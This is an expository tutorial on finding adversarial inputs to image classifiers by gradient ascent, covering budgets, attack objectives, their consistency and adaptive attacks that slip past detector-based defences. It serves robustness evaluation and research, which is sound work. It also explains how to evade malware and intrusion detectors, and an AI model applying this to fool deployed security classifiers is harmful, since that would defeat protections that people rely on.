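# Finding adversarial inputs by gradient ascent: the attack objective, the search and its local maxima

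## What is being searched for

An adversarial input is an input that has been deliberately changed, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer on it. The standard examples are photographs. An image classifier correctly labels a picture of a goldfish, but answers "chimpanzee" after a program alters the pixels so slightly that a person still sees a goldfish. Most such programs work by gradient ascent. They compute how the model's output would respond to a small change in each pixel, shift every pixel a little in the direction that favours a wrong answer, and repeat. In *Gradient Ascent*, a set of university course slides, Athitsos tried this on ResNet50V2, a publicly available classifier with 1,000 classes. The program tried to make the classifier assign each of 24 photographs to each of 11 wrong classes, and succeeded in 239 of 264 attempts.

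The method dates from 2013. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), earlier research on evading classifiers had covered linear classifiers and models that split the inputs into two sets, one of them convex (free of dents), which leaves out neural networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues worked out the gradients for neural networks too in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), and used the method to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for images they found by searching for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label. They report finding one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise causes far fewer errors.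 On one of their small digit classifiers, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (pixels run from 0 to 1) caused no errors on the training images, while changes found by search, with an average size of 0.058, caused an error on every one.

People run the search to test a model or to train it. Biggio and colleagues wanted designers to know how well a classifier performs under attack before choosing it. In adversarial training, the developer runs the search during training and has the model learn from the results. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits and got the ordinary test error below 1.2 percent, against 1.6 percent for a network of the same size with weight decay alone. The gain was modest, because careful use of dropout, a standard training technique, already got such a network to about 1.3 percent.

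### From pixels to an answer

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input and returns one class from a fixed set. For example, a picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in many experiments in this field, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A neural network passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class.

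Logits can have any size or sign. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities, positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Take a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox, and a photograph of a cat on which the logits come out as 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit, since softmax keeps the order.

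A network's output depends on its weights as well as on the input image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) omits the weights from its notation because the weights stay fixed during an attack.

### The gradient with respect to the input

Training and attacking both begin with a loss, written $L(\theta, x, y)$: a number that is high when a model with weights $\theta$ does badly on input $x$, whose right label is $y$. (Cross-entropy is the usual choice; the next section looks at whether an attacker should make the same one.) The gradient of the loss is a list of its rates of change, one for each quantity that may vary. In training the weights may vary and the data stay put:

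$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

In an attack it is the other way round, and the sign flips:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are small step sizes. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which changes the model's behaviour on all inputs. The attack adjusts one picture to raise the loss and leaves the model unchanged.

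Backpropagation computes both gradients. It runs the input forward through the network, stores the intermediate values, and then works backwards from the loss, using the chain rule to multiply the rates of change of successive layers. Training uses the gradient for the weights, and an attack continues the calculation back through the first layer to get the gradient for the pixels.

Biggio and colleagues write this out for a network with one hidden layer and a single output score $g$ between 0 and 1. Let $a_k$ be the output of hidden unit $k$, $v_{ki}$ the weight from pixel $i$ to that unit, and $w_k$ the weight from the unit to the output. With the S-shaped sigmoid function at both layers,

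$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_k w_k\,a_k(1-a_k)\,v_{ki}$$

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. A small rise in pixel $i$ changes the input of unit $k$ at the rate $v_{ki}$, and the unit's output changes with its input at the rate $a_k(1-a_k)$. The weight $w_k$ scales the unit's contribution, the sum adds the contributions of all units, and $g(1-g)$ is the derivative of the final sigmoid. Every quantity in the expression is either a weight or a value that the forward run has already produced. A deeper network only adds more factors of the same kind.

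### How far the input may move

The search is pointless without a limit on how much the image can change, since a program could replace the goldfish with a real photograph of a chimpanzee. A success rate also means little unless one knows how much the images changed. Athitsos set no explicit limit, and making the steps ten times as long raised the number of successes from 239 to 259 out of 264, but it also made the pictures noisier and further from the originals.

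So the tester fixes an allowed set, the collection of changed inputs that the search may use, before starting. Usually it contains everything within a certain distance of the original, and that distance is the budget, written $\varepsilon$. Two ways of measuring distance dominate. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the individual pixels, then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

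The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, however many pixels change. The L2 norm is straight-line distance. The two norms can rank the same two changes differently. Turning one pixel of an MNIST digit from black to white measures 1 in both norms. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 measures 0.1 in L-infinity but 2.8 in L2, because the square root of 784 is 28. A result under one norm therefore doesn't carry over to the other, and a budget is meaningless unless its norm is stated.

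Carlini and Wagner say that no such distance perfectly measures what looks similar to a person. Other problems need other sets. In the PDF work, removing content from a malicious file wasn't feasible, so an attack could only add it. The MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, mention small rotations and shifts of an image, which can be large in either norm but matter little to a viewer.

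All of this assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the allowed set, which is false for large budgets. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attack can change any test image into the same blank grey square by setting every pixel to 0.5, and no classifier can label that square correctly for all of the images.

### The maximisation problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the search the form that most later work uses. For one test input $x$ with right label $y$, find

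$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes. They focus on changes within an L-infinity budget. The inputs don't interact, so, as *Wild Patterns* (2017), a retrospective on the field, points out, an attacker can optimise them one at a time. A test on 10,000 images is 10,000 separate searches.

Mądry and colleagues call this the inner maximisation because it sits inside a larger problem, which is adversarial training:

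$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. In practice the developer takes a batch of training inputs, searches for the worst permitted change to each under the current weights, updates the weights on the changed inputs, and moves to the next batch. If the inner maximum is small enough for an input, no permitted change to that input can fool the model. This guarantee depends on the true maximum, which may be higher than the highest value the search found. A weak search therefore trains the model on easy examples and, if used to test the model afterwards, makes the result look better than it is. Mądry and colleagues reported accuracy above 89 percent on MNIST, and 46 percent on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, against the strongest attacks they tried.

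### What "a local maximum of test error" can mean

A tester cares about an input's 0-1 error, which is simpler than a loss. It is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Gradient ascent can't maximize this error directly.

In the cat example, suppose a small change to the photograph moves the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.6, 1.4 and 0. The probability of "cat" drops from 0.67 to 0.49, which is progress for the attacker, but "cat" still leads and the 0-1 error is still 0. A slightly larger change moves the logits to 1.4, 1.5 and 0, so "dog" takes the lead and the error jumps to 1. The 0-1 error has zero gradient on both sides of the jump and no gradient at the jump itself, so gradient ascent on it would never take a first step. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) describes the same obstacle in training, where the classification error is a discontinuous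 function of the weights and developers minimise a smoother substitute.

The phrase "local maxima of the test error surface" appears in the literature, but it refers to a different attack. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) studies an attacker who adds one bad example to the training data of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The trained model's error on held-out data depends on where the bad example lies, and plotting the error against that position gives a surface with hills and valleys. Even in this attack, the search climbs a substitute for the error, the hinge loss, which grows steadily as held-out points fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary or too close to it. In the runs shown on pairs of MNIST digits, one added point raised the error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent.

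When the trained model is fixed, its error on an unchanged test set is a single number, so there is nothing to maximize. Gradient ascent instead varies the input around each test image to increase the attack objective, a function used in place of the 0-1 error. In this setting, "a local maximum of test error" loosely means a local maximum of the attack objective, which is an input with a higher value than all permitted inputs near it.

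The search can fail in two ways. It can stop at a local maximum that isn't adversarial when a higher one elsewhere in the allowed set is. Biggio and colleagues (2013), whose search minimizes a maliciousness score, warn that it may end in a local minimum where the detector still flags the file. The objective can also be a poor proxy for misclassification, so that even its global maximum is an input the model classifies correctly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this criticism of objectives that are only upper bounds on the error.

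### From single searches to an error rate

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images and the budget is fixed. The model misclassifies 600 of them unmodified, and these count as failures without any search because the budget allows an image to be left unchanged. The tester runs the search on the other 9,400 and finds an adversarial input for 4,200 of them. The measured adversarial error is therefore 4,800 out of 10,000, or 48 percent.

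The adversarial error itself is the share of test images whose allowed set contains an adversarial input, whether or not anybody has found it. For 4,800 images the matter is settled, since anyone can feed in the changed picture and check the answer. For the other 5,200 it is open. Some may have no adversarial input within the budget, and on others the search may have stalled or climbed the wrong function. So 48 percent means "at least 48 percent". If a better search broke 300 more images the figure would rise to 51 percent, and no further search could bring it down again. Robust accuracy, which is 1 minus the adversarial error, is at most 52 percent here, and the accuracies that Mądry and colleagues measured are ceilings in the same sense. (Dividing 4,200 by 9,400 gives an attack success rate of about 45 percent, which is a different statistic from the same experiment.)

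Carlini and Wagner argue that an attack can only give an upper bound on a network's robustness, and that a lower bound requires a proof. They add that the upper bound may be useless if the attack is weak. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, was an extreme example. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the network, found adversarial inputs for every image they tried on distilled networks.

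## Choosing an objective that measures whether the attack works

Defensive distillation is one of many defences that looked strong until they were tested with a better search. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of each to well below what its developers had reported. Nearly all of those developers had run an adaptive attack, meaning a search designed for the defence being tested. For five of the thirteen, Tramèr and colleagues list the attack objective as part of the problem, because the search maximised a function that was a poor measure of success.

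They test an objective by imagining a perfect optimiser, one that always finds the highest point of the objective in the allowed set. The objective is inconsistent if that point can be an input the model classifies correctly even though the set contains an adversarial input elsewhere. More steps and restarts then don't help, because they only bring the search closer to the wrong point. With a consistent objective, higher values mean a stronger attack, and the highest point is an adversarial input whenever the set contains one.

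We can often tell whether an objective measures the attack's success without running the attack. If the objective gives every wrong answer a higher value than every right answer, it is highest at an input the model gets wrong whenever the allowed set contains one, whatever the model and the budget. If some right answers get higher values than some wrong ones, the search may end at an input the model gets right even when the set contains one it gets wrong, and how often that happens depends on the model.

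### Four objectives

Most searches start from cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class $y$:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log p_y$$

The cross-entropy rises whenever the probability of the correct class falls, regardless of which other classes gain probability. If a model gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.4 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.3 for fox, it classifies the photograph correctly. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.6 and 0, it misclassifies the photograph as a dog. The cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases.

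The margin compares the right class with its strongest rival. In terms of the logits $z$,

$$M = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

This is positive when the model is wrong and negative when it is right, so it passes the paper test with zero as the dividing line. (At exactly zero there is a tie, and conventions differ on whether a tie counts as an error.)

The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, divides the margin by the gap between the largest logit and the third-largest:

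$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The subscripts in brackets number the logits from the top down. DLR has the same sign as the margin, so it passes the test too. It lies between −1 and 0 on right answers and reaches 1 once the right class has dropped to third place. The division makes DLR independent of the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a model's logits by 100 leaves DLR unchanged, but it brings the cross-entropy on a confident right answer so close to zero that a computer may round it to zero. Croce and Hein brought DLR into AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks that runs it alongside cross-entropy, as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes.

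A targeted loss aims at one chosen wrong class $t$. The simplest version is $z_t - z_y$. Carlini and Wagner instead compare the target with all other classes:

$$T = z_t - \max_{i \neq t} z_i$$

This objective is positive only if the model's answer is $t$. A negative maximum shows that no permitted change produces the answer $t$, but a permitted change may still produce some other wrong answer. To cover every error, the tester has to run a targeted search for each wrong class.

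### Where cross-entropy leaves the answer open

Cross-entropy fails the paper test when there are three or more classes. We can calculate by how much for $K$ classes, using natural logarithms.

If the cross-entropy is below $\log 2$, the correct class has a probability above one half. Every other class must then have a lower probability, so the model's answer is correct.

If the cross-entropy loss is above $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the right class has a probability below $1/K$. The other $K-1$ classes then share more than $(K-1)/K$, so at least one of them has a probability above $1/K$, and the model's answer is wrong.

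When the loss is between $\log 2$ and $\log K$, the model can be right or wrong. The right class has a probability between $1/K$ and $1/2$, which leaves more than half of the total for the wrong classes. The model is wrong if one wrong class gets all of that remainder, but right if the remainder is spread evenly, because each wrong class then has a probability below $1/K$.

With ten classes the open band runs from 0.69 to 2.30, and with 1,000 classes from 0.69 to 6.91. If a perfect optimiser of cross-entropy finds a maximum below $\log 2$, this proves that the allowed set holds no adversarial input. If the maximum is above $\log K$, the input that reaches it is adversarial. When the maximum falls in the band and the model classifies that input correctly, the tester still doesn't know whether another input in the set is adversarial.

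*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives two inputs that fall in the band. Both are versions of the same image, changed within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the classifier has ten classes. The margins and DLR values in the table follow from the paper's logits.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Highest probability of a wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
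| Model's answer | right | wrong |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| DLR | −0.36 | 0.13 |

Cross-entropy ranks A as the better attack because A lowers the probability of the right class further. But A spreads the lost probability over nine other classes, so the right class still comes first, while B puts most of it on one class, which overtakes the right one. Liu and colleagues call inputs like A "high-loss non-adversarial examples". The pair proves that cross-entropy can rank a failed attack above a successful one when both inputs are reachable. It doesn't prove that the input with the highest cross-entropy in this image's allowed set is correctly classified, since the search that found A may have stopped early.

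### Climbing an upper bound

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey's dissertation, gives a more general argument against cross-entropy as an attack objective. Developers train on a surrogate loss that is never smaller than the 0-1 error, so a small surrogate loss guarantees a small error. An attacker wants the error to be large, but the surrogate loss can be large even when the error is zero. The attacker should therefore maximise something that is equivalent to the error or never larger than it, while the developer can keep minimising the surrogate loss.

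(A technicality: cross-entropy in natural logarithms can be as low as 0.69 on a wrong answer, so it is not quite an upper bound on an error of 1. Dividing it by $\log 2$ fixes this and leaves the ranking of inputs as it was.)

The dissertation illustrates the point with two sets of class probabilities, where the first class is the right one and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number:

$$A = \left(\tfrac1K + \epsilon,\ \tfrac1K - \epsilon,\ \tfrac1K, \dots, \tfrac1K\right), \qquad B = \left(\tfrac12 - \epsilon,\ \tfrac12 + \epsilon,\ 0, \dots, 0\right)$$

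The model classifies A correctly but misclassifies B. With ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the cross-entropy is 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B, so a search maximizing cross-entropy that could reach both would end at A and miss the adversarial input.

According to the dissertation, the surrogate can be "arbitrarily large" while the error is still zero. This is true of upper bounds in general, because the inequality doesn't limit how loose the bound can be, but it is too strong for cross-entropy on a given classifier. The cross-entropy of a right answer can't exceed $\log K$, which is 2.30 on CIFAR-10 and 6.91 on a classifier with 1,000 classes. The loss at A grows without limit only if the number of classes does too and $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. The objection still holds, because it only requires one right answer to have a higher loss than one wrong answer, which is possible with three classes.

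Robey's alternative is the margin $z_j - z_y$, the logit of a wrong class $j$ minus the logit of the right class $y$, and he proves that it is equivalent to the 0-1 error for the attacker's purposes. If the highest margin over all wrong classes and all permitted changes is positive, some wrong class beats the right one at the point where that margin is reached, so the point is an adversarial input. If it is negative, the right class beats every other class throughout the allowed set, so no adversarial input exists. The proof works for any classifier that predicts the class with the highest logit, whereas an earlier result of the same kind covered only linear functions.

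The guarantee is about inputs to a single model, so it doesn't justify comparing two models by their average margin or the average of any other smooth objective. Suppose that after the worst permitted changes, model P is right on all 100 test images, each by a margin of −0.01. Model Q is right on one image, by −10, and wrong on the other 99, by 0.001. The average margin is −0.01 for P and about −0.10 for Q, so Q looks more robust even though its adversarial error is 99 percent and P's is zero. Le and colleagues prove more generally that a loss always ranks models in the same order as their robust accuracy only if it is a positive multiple of the 0-1 error, plus a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy, the margin and DLR all fail that condition because they vary among right answers. The search needs a smooth objective to climb, but the tester should count errors when comparing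 models afterwards.

### Two classes

With two classes the open band disappears, because $\log K$ is $\log 2$. Writing $M$ for the margin, the cross-entropy is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = \log\left(1 + e^{M}\right)$$

which rises whenever $M$ rises. Cross-entropy and margin therefore rank all inputs alike, and a perfect optimiser would do equally well with either. (Their gradients differ in length, which may matter to an imperfect one.)

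That doesn't make every objective safe on a two-class problem. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) tests detectors that label rows of power-grid measurements as cyberattacks or natural events. One is a support vector machine that uses a simulated quantum circuit to measure how similar two rows are. Islam and Shihavuddin attacked it using the ordinary classification loss and, separately, a distance objective, which lowers a row's average similarity to the support vectors, the training rows that determine the model's decisions.

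They report macro-F1, which scores each class on missed cases and false alarms, then averages the two scores. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.50. Before the attack, the detector scores 0.56. Gradient ascent on the loss lowers this to 0.013 with a budget of 0.3 standard deviations per input component, so nearly every label is wrong. Gradient ascent on the distance leaves the score between 0.49 and 0.57 at budgets up to 0.5, and never lowers it below 0.441, even at a budget of 2.

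The distance search did well on its own objective. In a first run at the largest budget, it cut the similarity to 2.7 percent of its original value, a reduction 6.2 times greater than the loss search achieved. But once rows are far from every support vector, the detector gives nearly all of them the same label (96 percent in one measurement), and a constant answer is right for one of the two classes. A detector that labels everything an attack still scores about 0.415. The problem was therefore the inconsistent objective rather than the search. This evidence is clear but narrow, since it comes from a single model on one dataset, and the detector was barely better than guessing before the attack.

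### Seven objectives compared in 2016

Carlini and Wagner were the first in this line of work to treat the choice of objective as an experiment. Their searches look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer $t$, so they minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where $f$ should be zero or less exactly when the model answers $t$, and the constant $c$ sets how much the wrong answer counts against the size of the change. They tried seven candidates for $f$. In words:

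- $f_1$ is based on cross-entropy.
- $f_2$ is the lead of the strongest other class over the target, in probabilities, cut off at zero. $f_3$ is a smoothed version of it.
- $f_4$ is the amount by which the target's probability falls short of one half, cut off at zero.
- $f_5$ is based on the logarithm of the target's probability.
- $f_6$ is the same lead as in $f_2$, but in logits. $f_7$ is a smoothed version of it.

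(Two of the published formulas seem to contain misprints. The one for $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.)

Not all of these meet the stated requirement. If the target class $t$ has a probability of 0.4 and two other classes have 0.3 each, the model already classifies the input as $t$, but $f_4$ is still 0.1.

They ran every candidate on 1,000 random MNIST cases, with three methods of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. For each case they tried 20 values of $c$, chosen by binary search, and took 10,000 steps for each value. The table gives the results for one method, a change of variables that keeps pixels in range automatically. "Average" means a random target class, and "hardest" means the target class that was most difficult to reach.

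| Objective | Average: success | Average: L2 distance | Hardest: success | Hardest: L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| $f_2$ | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| $f_3$ | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| $f_4$ | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| $f_5$ | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
| $f_6$ | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| $f_7$ | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The distances cover only successful attacks, so the short distances for $f_2$ to $f_4$ come from the easier cases. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, with changes about 25 percent larger than those of $f_6$ for an average target, while $f_2$ to $f_4, which use plain probabilities, often failed. These results don't support Carlini and Wagner's claim that cross-entropy is the worst of the seven objectives.

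$f_2$ and $f_6$ have the same sign on every input, so a perfect optimiser would find an adversarial input with either one. In practice, $f_2$ succeeded in 44 percent of the average cases and $f_6$ in all of them. Carlini and Wagner attribute the trouble with $f_1$ and $f_4$ to the shape of the softmax. Near the original image the probability of the target class is almost flat, with an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$, compared with $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial input. The search only starts moving if $c$ is enormous (a million on average for $f_4$). Once the search leaves the flat region, the same $c$ is far too large, and the penalty on the size of the change has almost no effect. This explanation fits $f_4$ well but fits cross-entropy ($f_1$) less well, since taking the logarithm undoes most of the flatness. Either way, the experiment is mainly evidence about how easy the objectives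 are to climb, and weaker evidence about their consistency.

They built their own L2 attack on $f_6$, with one addition:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

The number $\kappa$ is the lead that the target class must reach before the objective stops improving. "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" sets $\kappa = 0$, so the objective stops improving once the target draws level, and the search finishes close to the decision boundary. This closeness matters for defences that try to detect attacks.

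### A staged objective

Robey's argument supports using the margin, and Carlini and Wagner's experiment supports measuring it in logits. Liu and colleagues instead designed their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), to maximise $p_\tau - p_y$, where $p_\tau$ is the highest probability of any wrong class. This difference has the same sign as the margin, so it is consistent. But they argue that lowering $p_y$ and raising $p_\tau$ are only partly the same task, and that a search on the difference tends to get stuck. So they split the search into stages, each starting where the previous one ended.

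Stage 1 maximises $-p_y$, which just takes probability away from the right class. From stage 2 on the objective is a ratio. While the model is still right, it comes to

$$\frac{p_\tau - p_y}{p_\tau - p_{(n)} + \zeta}$$

where $p_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th largest probability, $n$ is the number of the stage, and $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator is negative, so the ratio rises when the gap to the right class closes, and also when the denominator grows because $p_{(n)}$ falls. Once the model is wrong, the denominator changes form so that pushing $p_{(n)}$ down still raises the ratio. Stage 3 thus squeezes the third-ranked class, stage 4 the fourth, and so on, in the hope that the strongest wrong class picks up what they lose.

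Input A from the earlier table shows the difference this makes. Its three highest probabilities are 30.25, 20.24 and 9.83 percent, which gives a stage 3 ratio of −0.96. Moving five percentage points from the third-ranked class to the strongest wrong class raises the ratio to −0.32, although the model is still right. Cross-entropy stays at 1.196 because the correct class's probability hasn't changed, so a search on cross-entropy would have made no progress by that measure.

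A 500-step run of SDM repeats its cycle of five stages four times, with 25 steps per stage. Liu and colleagues found these settings by trial and say they have no theory for them.

They also tried to count how often a failed input has a higher cross-entropy than a successful one. They trained six CIFAR-10 classifiers adversarially and looked for images on which PGD, the standard search on cross-entropy, failed while another attack succeeded. On one classifier, a ResNet-18, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 190 images where PGD had failed. PGD's failed inputs had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average than the successful ones. SDM failed on only 20 of the 190. Across all settings, they put the frequency of such high-loss failures at 1.5 to 3 percent. This is probably somewhat too high, because a positive average doesn't mean that the loss was higher in every case. In a comparison on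 another network, a ResNet-34, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded and PGD failed on 1.57 percent of the whole dataset, while the reverse happened on 1.84 percent.

The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, on that ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The rows are standard adversarial training and three later variants. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

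| Training method | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.55 | 56.28 | 57.28 | 58.79 |
| MART | 48.47 | 53.70 | 49.37 | 54.43 |
| HAT | 46.91 | 50.63 | 47.66 | 52.92 |
| LOAT | 45.10 | 49.28 | 45.96 | 51.04 |

On average, SDM gains 5.0 percentage points over PGD and 4.2 over APGD. Someone who tested the MART model with PGD alone would have overstated its robustness by at least six points. But Carlini and Wagner's older attack achieves most of the gain over PGD. On the three variants, it beats PGD by 3.7 to 5.2 points, and SDM adds another 0.7 to 2.3. Under L2 budgets, the older attack does badly and SDM's lead is larger. On the MART model, the L2 success rates are 60.42% for PGD, 48.60% for Carlini and Wagner, and 68.02% for SDM.

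These are Liu and colleagues' own tests, from a May 2026 preprint, and they slightly overstate the results. They write that SDM beats the other attacks at every budget, but their data show APGD slightly ahead at several of the larger ones, for example by 92.93 to 92.63 percent on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The band between $\log 2$ and $\log K$ may explain why. With a large budget, a search can often push the probability of the right class below $1/K$, where the cross-entropy is above $\log K$ and an error is guaranteed. They describe SDM as only comparable with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and more than one objective.

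### Defences with a detector

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack must both make the classifier wrong and get past the detector. An objective that is consistent for the classifier alone can therefore be inconsistent for the whole defence. Tramèr and colleagues work through an example, the defence that Roth and co-authors (2019) propose in "The Odds are Odd".

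Its detector relies on the idea that noise disturbs adversarial inputs more than ordinary ones. Let $c$ be the class the model predicts for an input $x'$, let $i$ be any other class, and let $\nu$ be random noise. The detector estimates

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[z_i(x'+\nu) - z_c(x'+\nu)\big]}_{s_1} \;+\; \underbrace{z_c(x') - z_i(x')}_{s_2}$$

The term $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead over class $i$ without noise, and $s_1$ is minus its average lead with noise. Their sum is the average amount by which noise reduces the lead. If the sum exceeds a threshold for any class $i$, the detector rejects the input. Roth and co-authors reported that the detector caught 71.4 percent of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

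Two standard objectives fail here for opposite reasons. PGD maximises the loss and keeps going after the classifier is wrong, so the wrong class ends up with an enormous lead. This makes $s_2$ abnormally large, which triggers the detector. A perfect optimiser would make this worse by increasing the lead further. Attacks like Carlini and Wagner's minimise the size of the change and stop just across the decision boundary. This keeps $s_2$ small, but a little noise is enough to change the predicted class, so $s_1$ is large and triggers the detector instead. A better optimiser doesn't help with this either, because it gets even closer to the boundary.

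Roth and co-authors had anticipated part of this and tested PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws of the noise so that the attack also works on noisy copies. EOT lowers $s_1$, but the objective still drives $s_2$ up, and the attack's success rate stayed low.

What the attack needs is an input with an ordinary lead and ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues pick an unmodified image $x_t$ from another class and minimise

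$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

so that the changed image gets the same logits as a normal picture of something else. A perfect match makes the classifier wrong and makes $s_2$ exactly as large as it is for an ordinary input. This fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17 percent of the attacks when it used one source of noise, and 10 percent when it used ten. (With ten sources the detector has to be more lenient on each, or it would raise too many false alarms.) The remaining detections are unsurprising, as matching the logits of the clean image does nothing directly about $s_1$. When Tramèr and colleagues applied EOT to the matching objective, the detection rate fell to zero, below the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary images. So EOT was a useful tool all along, but Roth and co-authors had combined it with the wrong objective.

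A close logit match is enough for the attack to succeed but isn't necessary. An image can fool the whole defence without matching the logits of the particular $x_t$ that the tester picked, so a failure to match proves little. Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to work poorly on adversarially trained classifiers, where earlier research had found it hard to give one image the logits of another.

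An attack can succeed even when its objective is inconsistent. Another of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier by Li and co-authors (2019), combines three networks, computes four terms for every class, and adds a detector that rejects unusual class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms, a cross-entropy, varied much between classes. They ran PGD on that term for the correct class and ignored the detector. The classifier's accuracy fell below 5 percent on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the detector caught only 20 percent of the attacks on MNIST and 10 percent on CIFAR-10. Most of the attacks therefore succeeded, although the objective was inconsistent for the defence as a whole. These successes count in full, because an inconsistent objective casts doubt only on the searches that fail.

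Directly minimising the quantity the detector checks, the most obvious way to include the detector in the objective, was slow and unsuccessful. Matching again worked better. On CIFAR-10, where the defence first passes each image through part of a standard pre-trained network, an attack that gave the image the same internal features as a picture from another class succeeded every time. On MNIST, matching succeeded about 90 percent of the time, but the defence is random and misclassifies even unmodified images in 5 to 10 percent of attempts. After fixing the random numbers, Tramèr and colleagues reached 100 percent success on MNIST with the plain cross-entropy term by checking the detector after every step and stopping as soon as an input got past it.

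An inconsistent objective doesn't explain every weak evaluation. For EMPIR, an ensemble defence among the thirteen, the lessons they list are to attack the parts of the defence that matter and to choose the right optimisation method.

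## Step direction, projection and step size

After choosing an objective, the tester needs a rule for moving the input. How far each pixel should move depends on the gradient and on the norm used to measure the budget.

### The best step on a linear objective

Write $J$ for the attack objective and $g$ for its gradient at the current input. For a small change $\delta$,

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

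Suppose for now that this is exact, so the objective is linear. The best step is then the $\delta$ within the budget that maximizes the sum.

Under an L-infinity budget, each pixel may move by up to $\varepsilon$ whatever the others do. Every pixel should therefore move the full distance, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

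Under an L2 budget the pixels share one allowance. The sum equals the length of $g$ times the length of $\delta$ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

Both are steepest ascent, each under its own norm.

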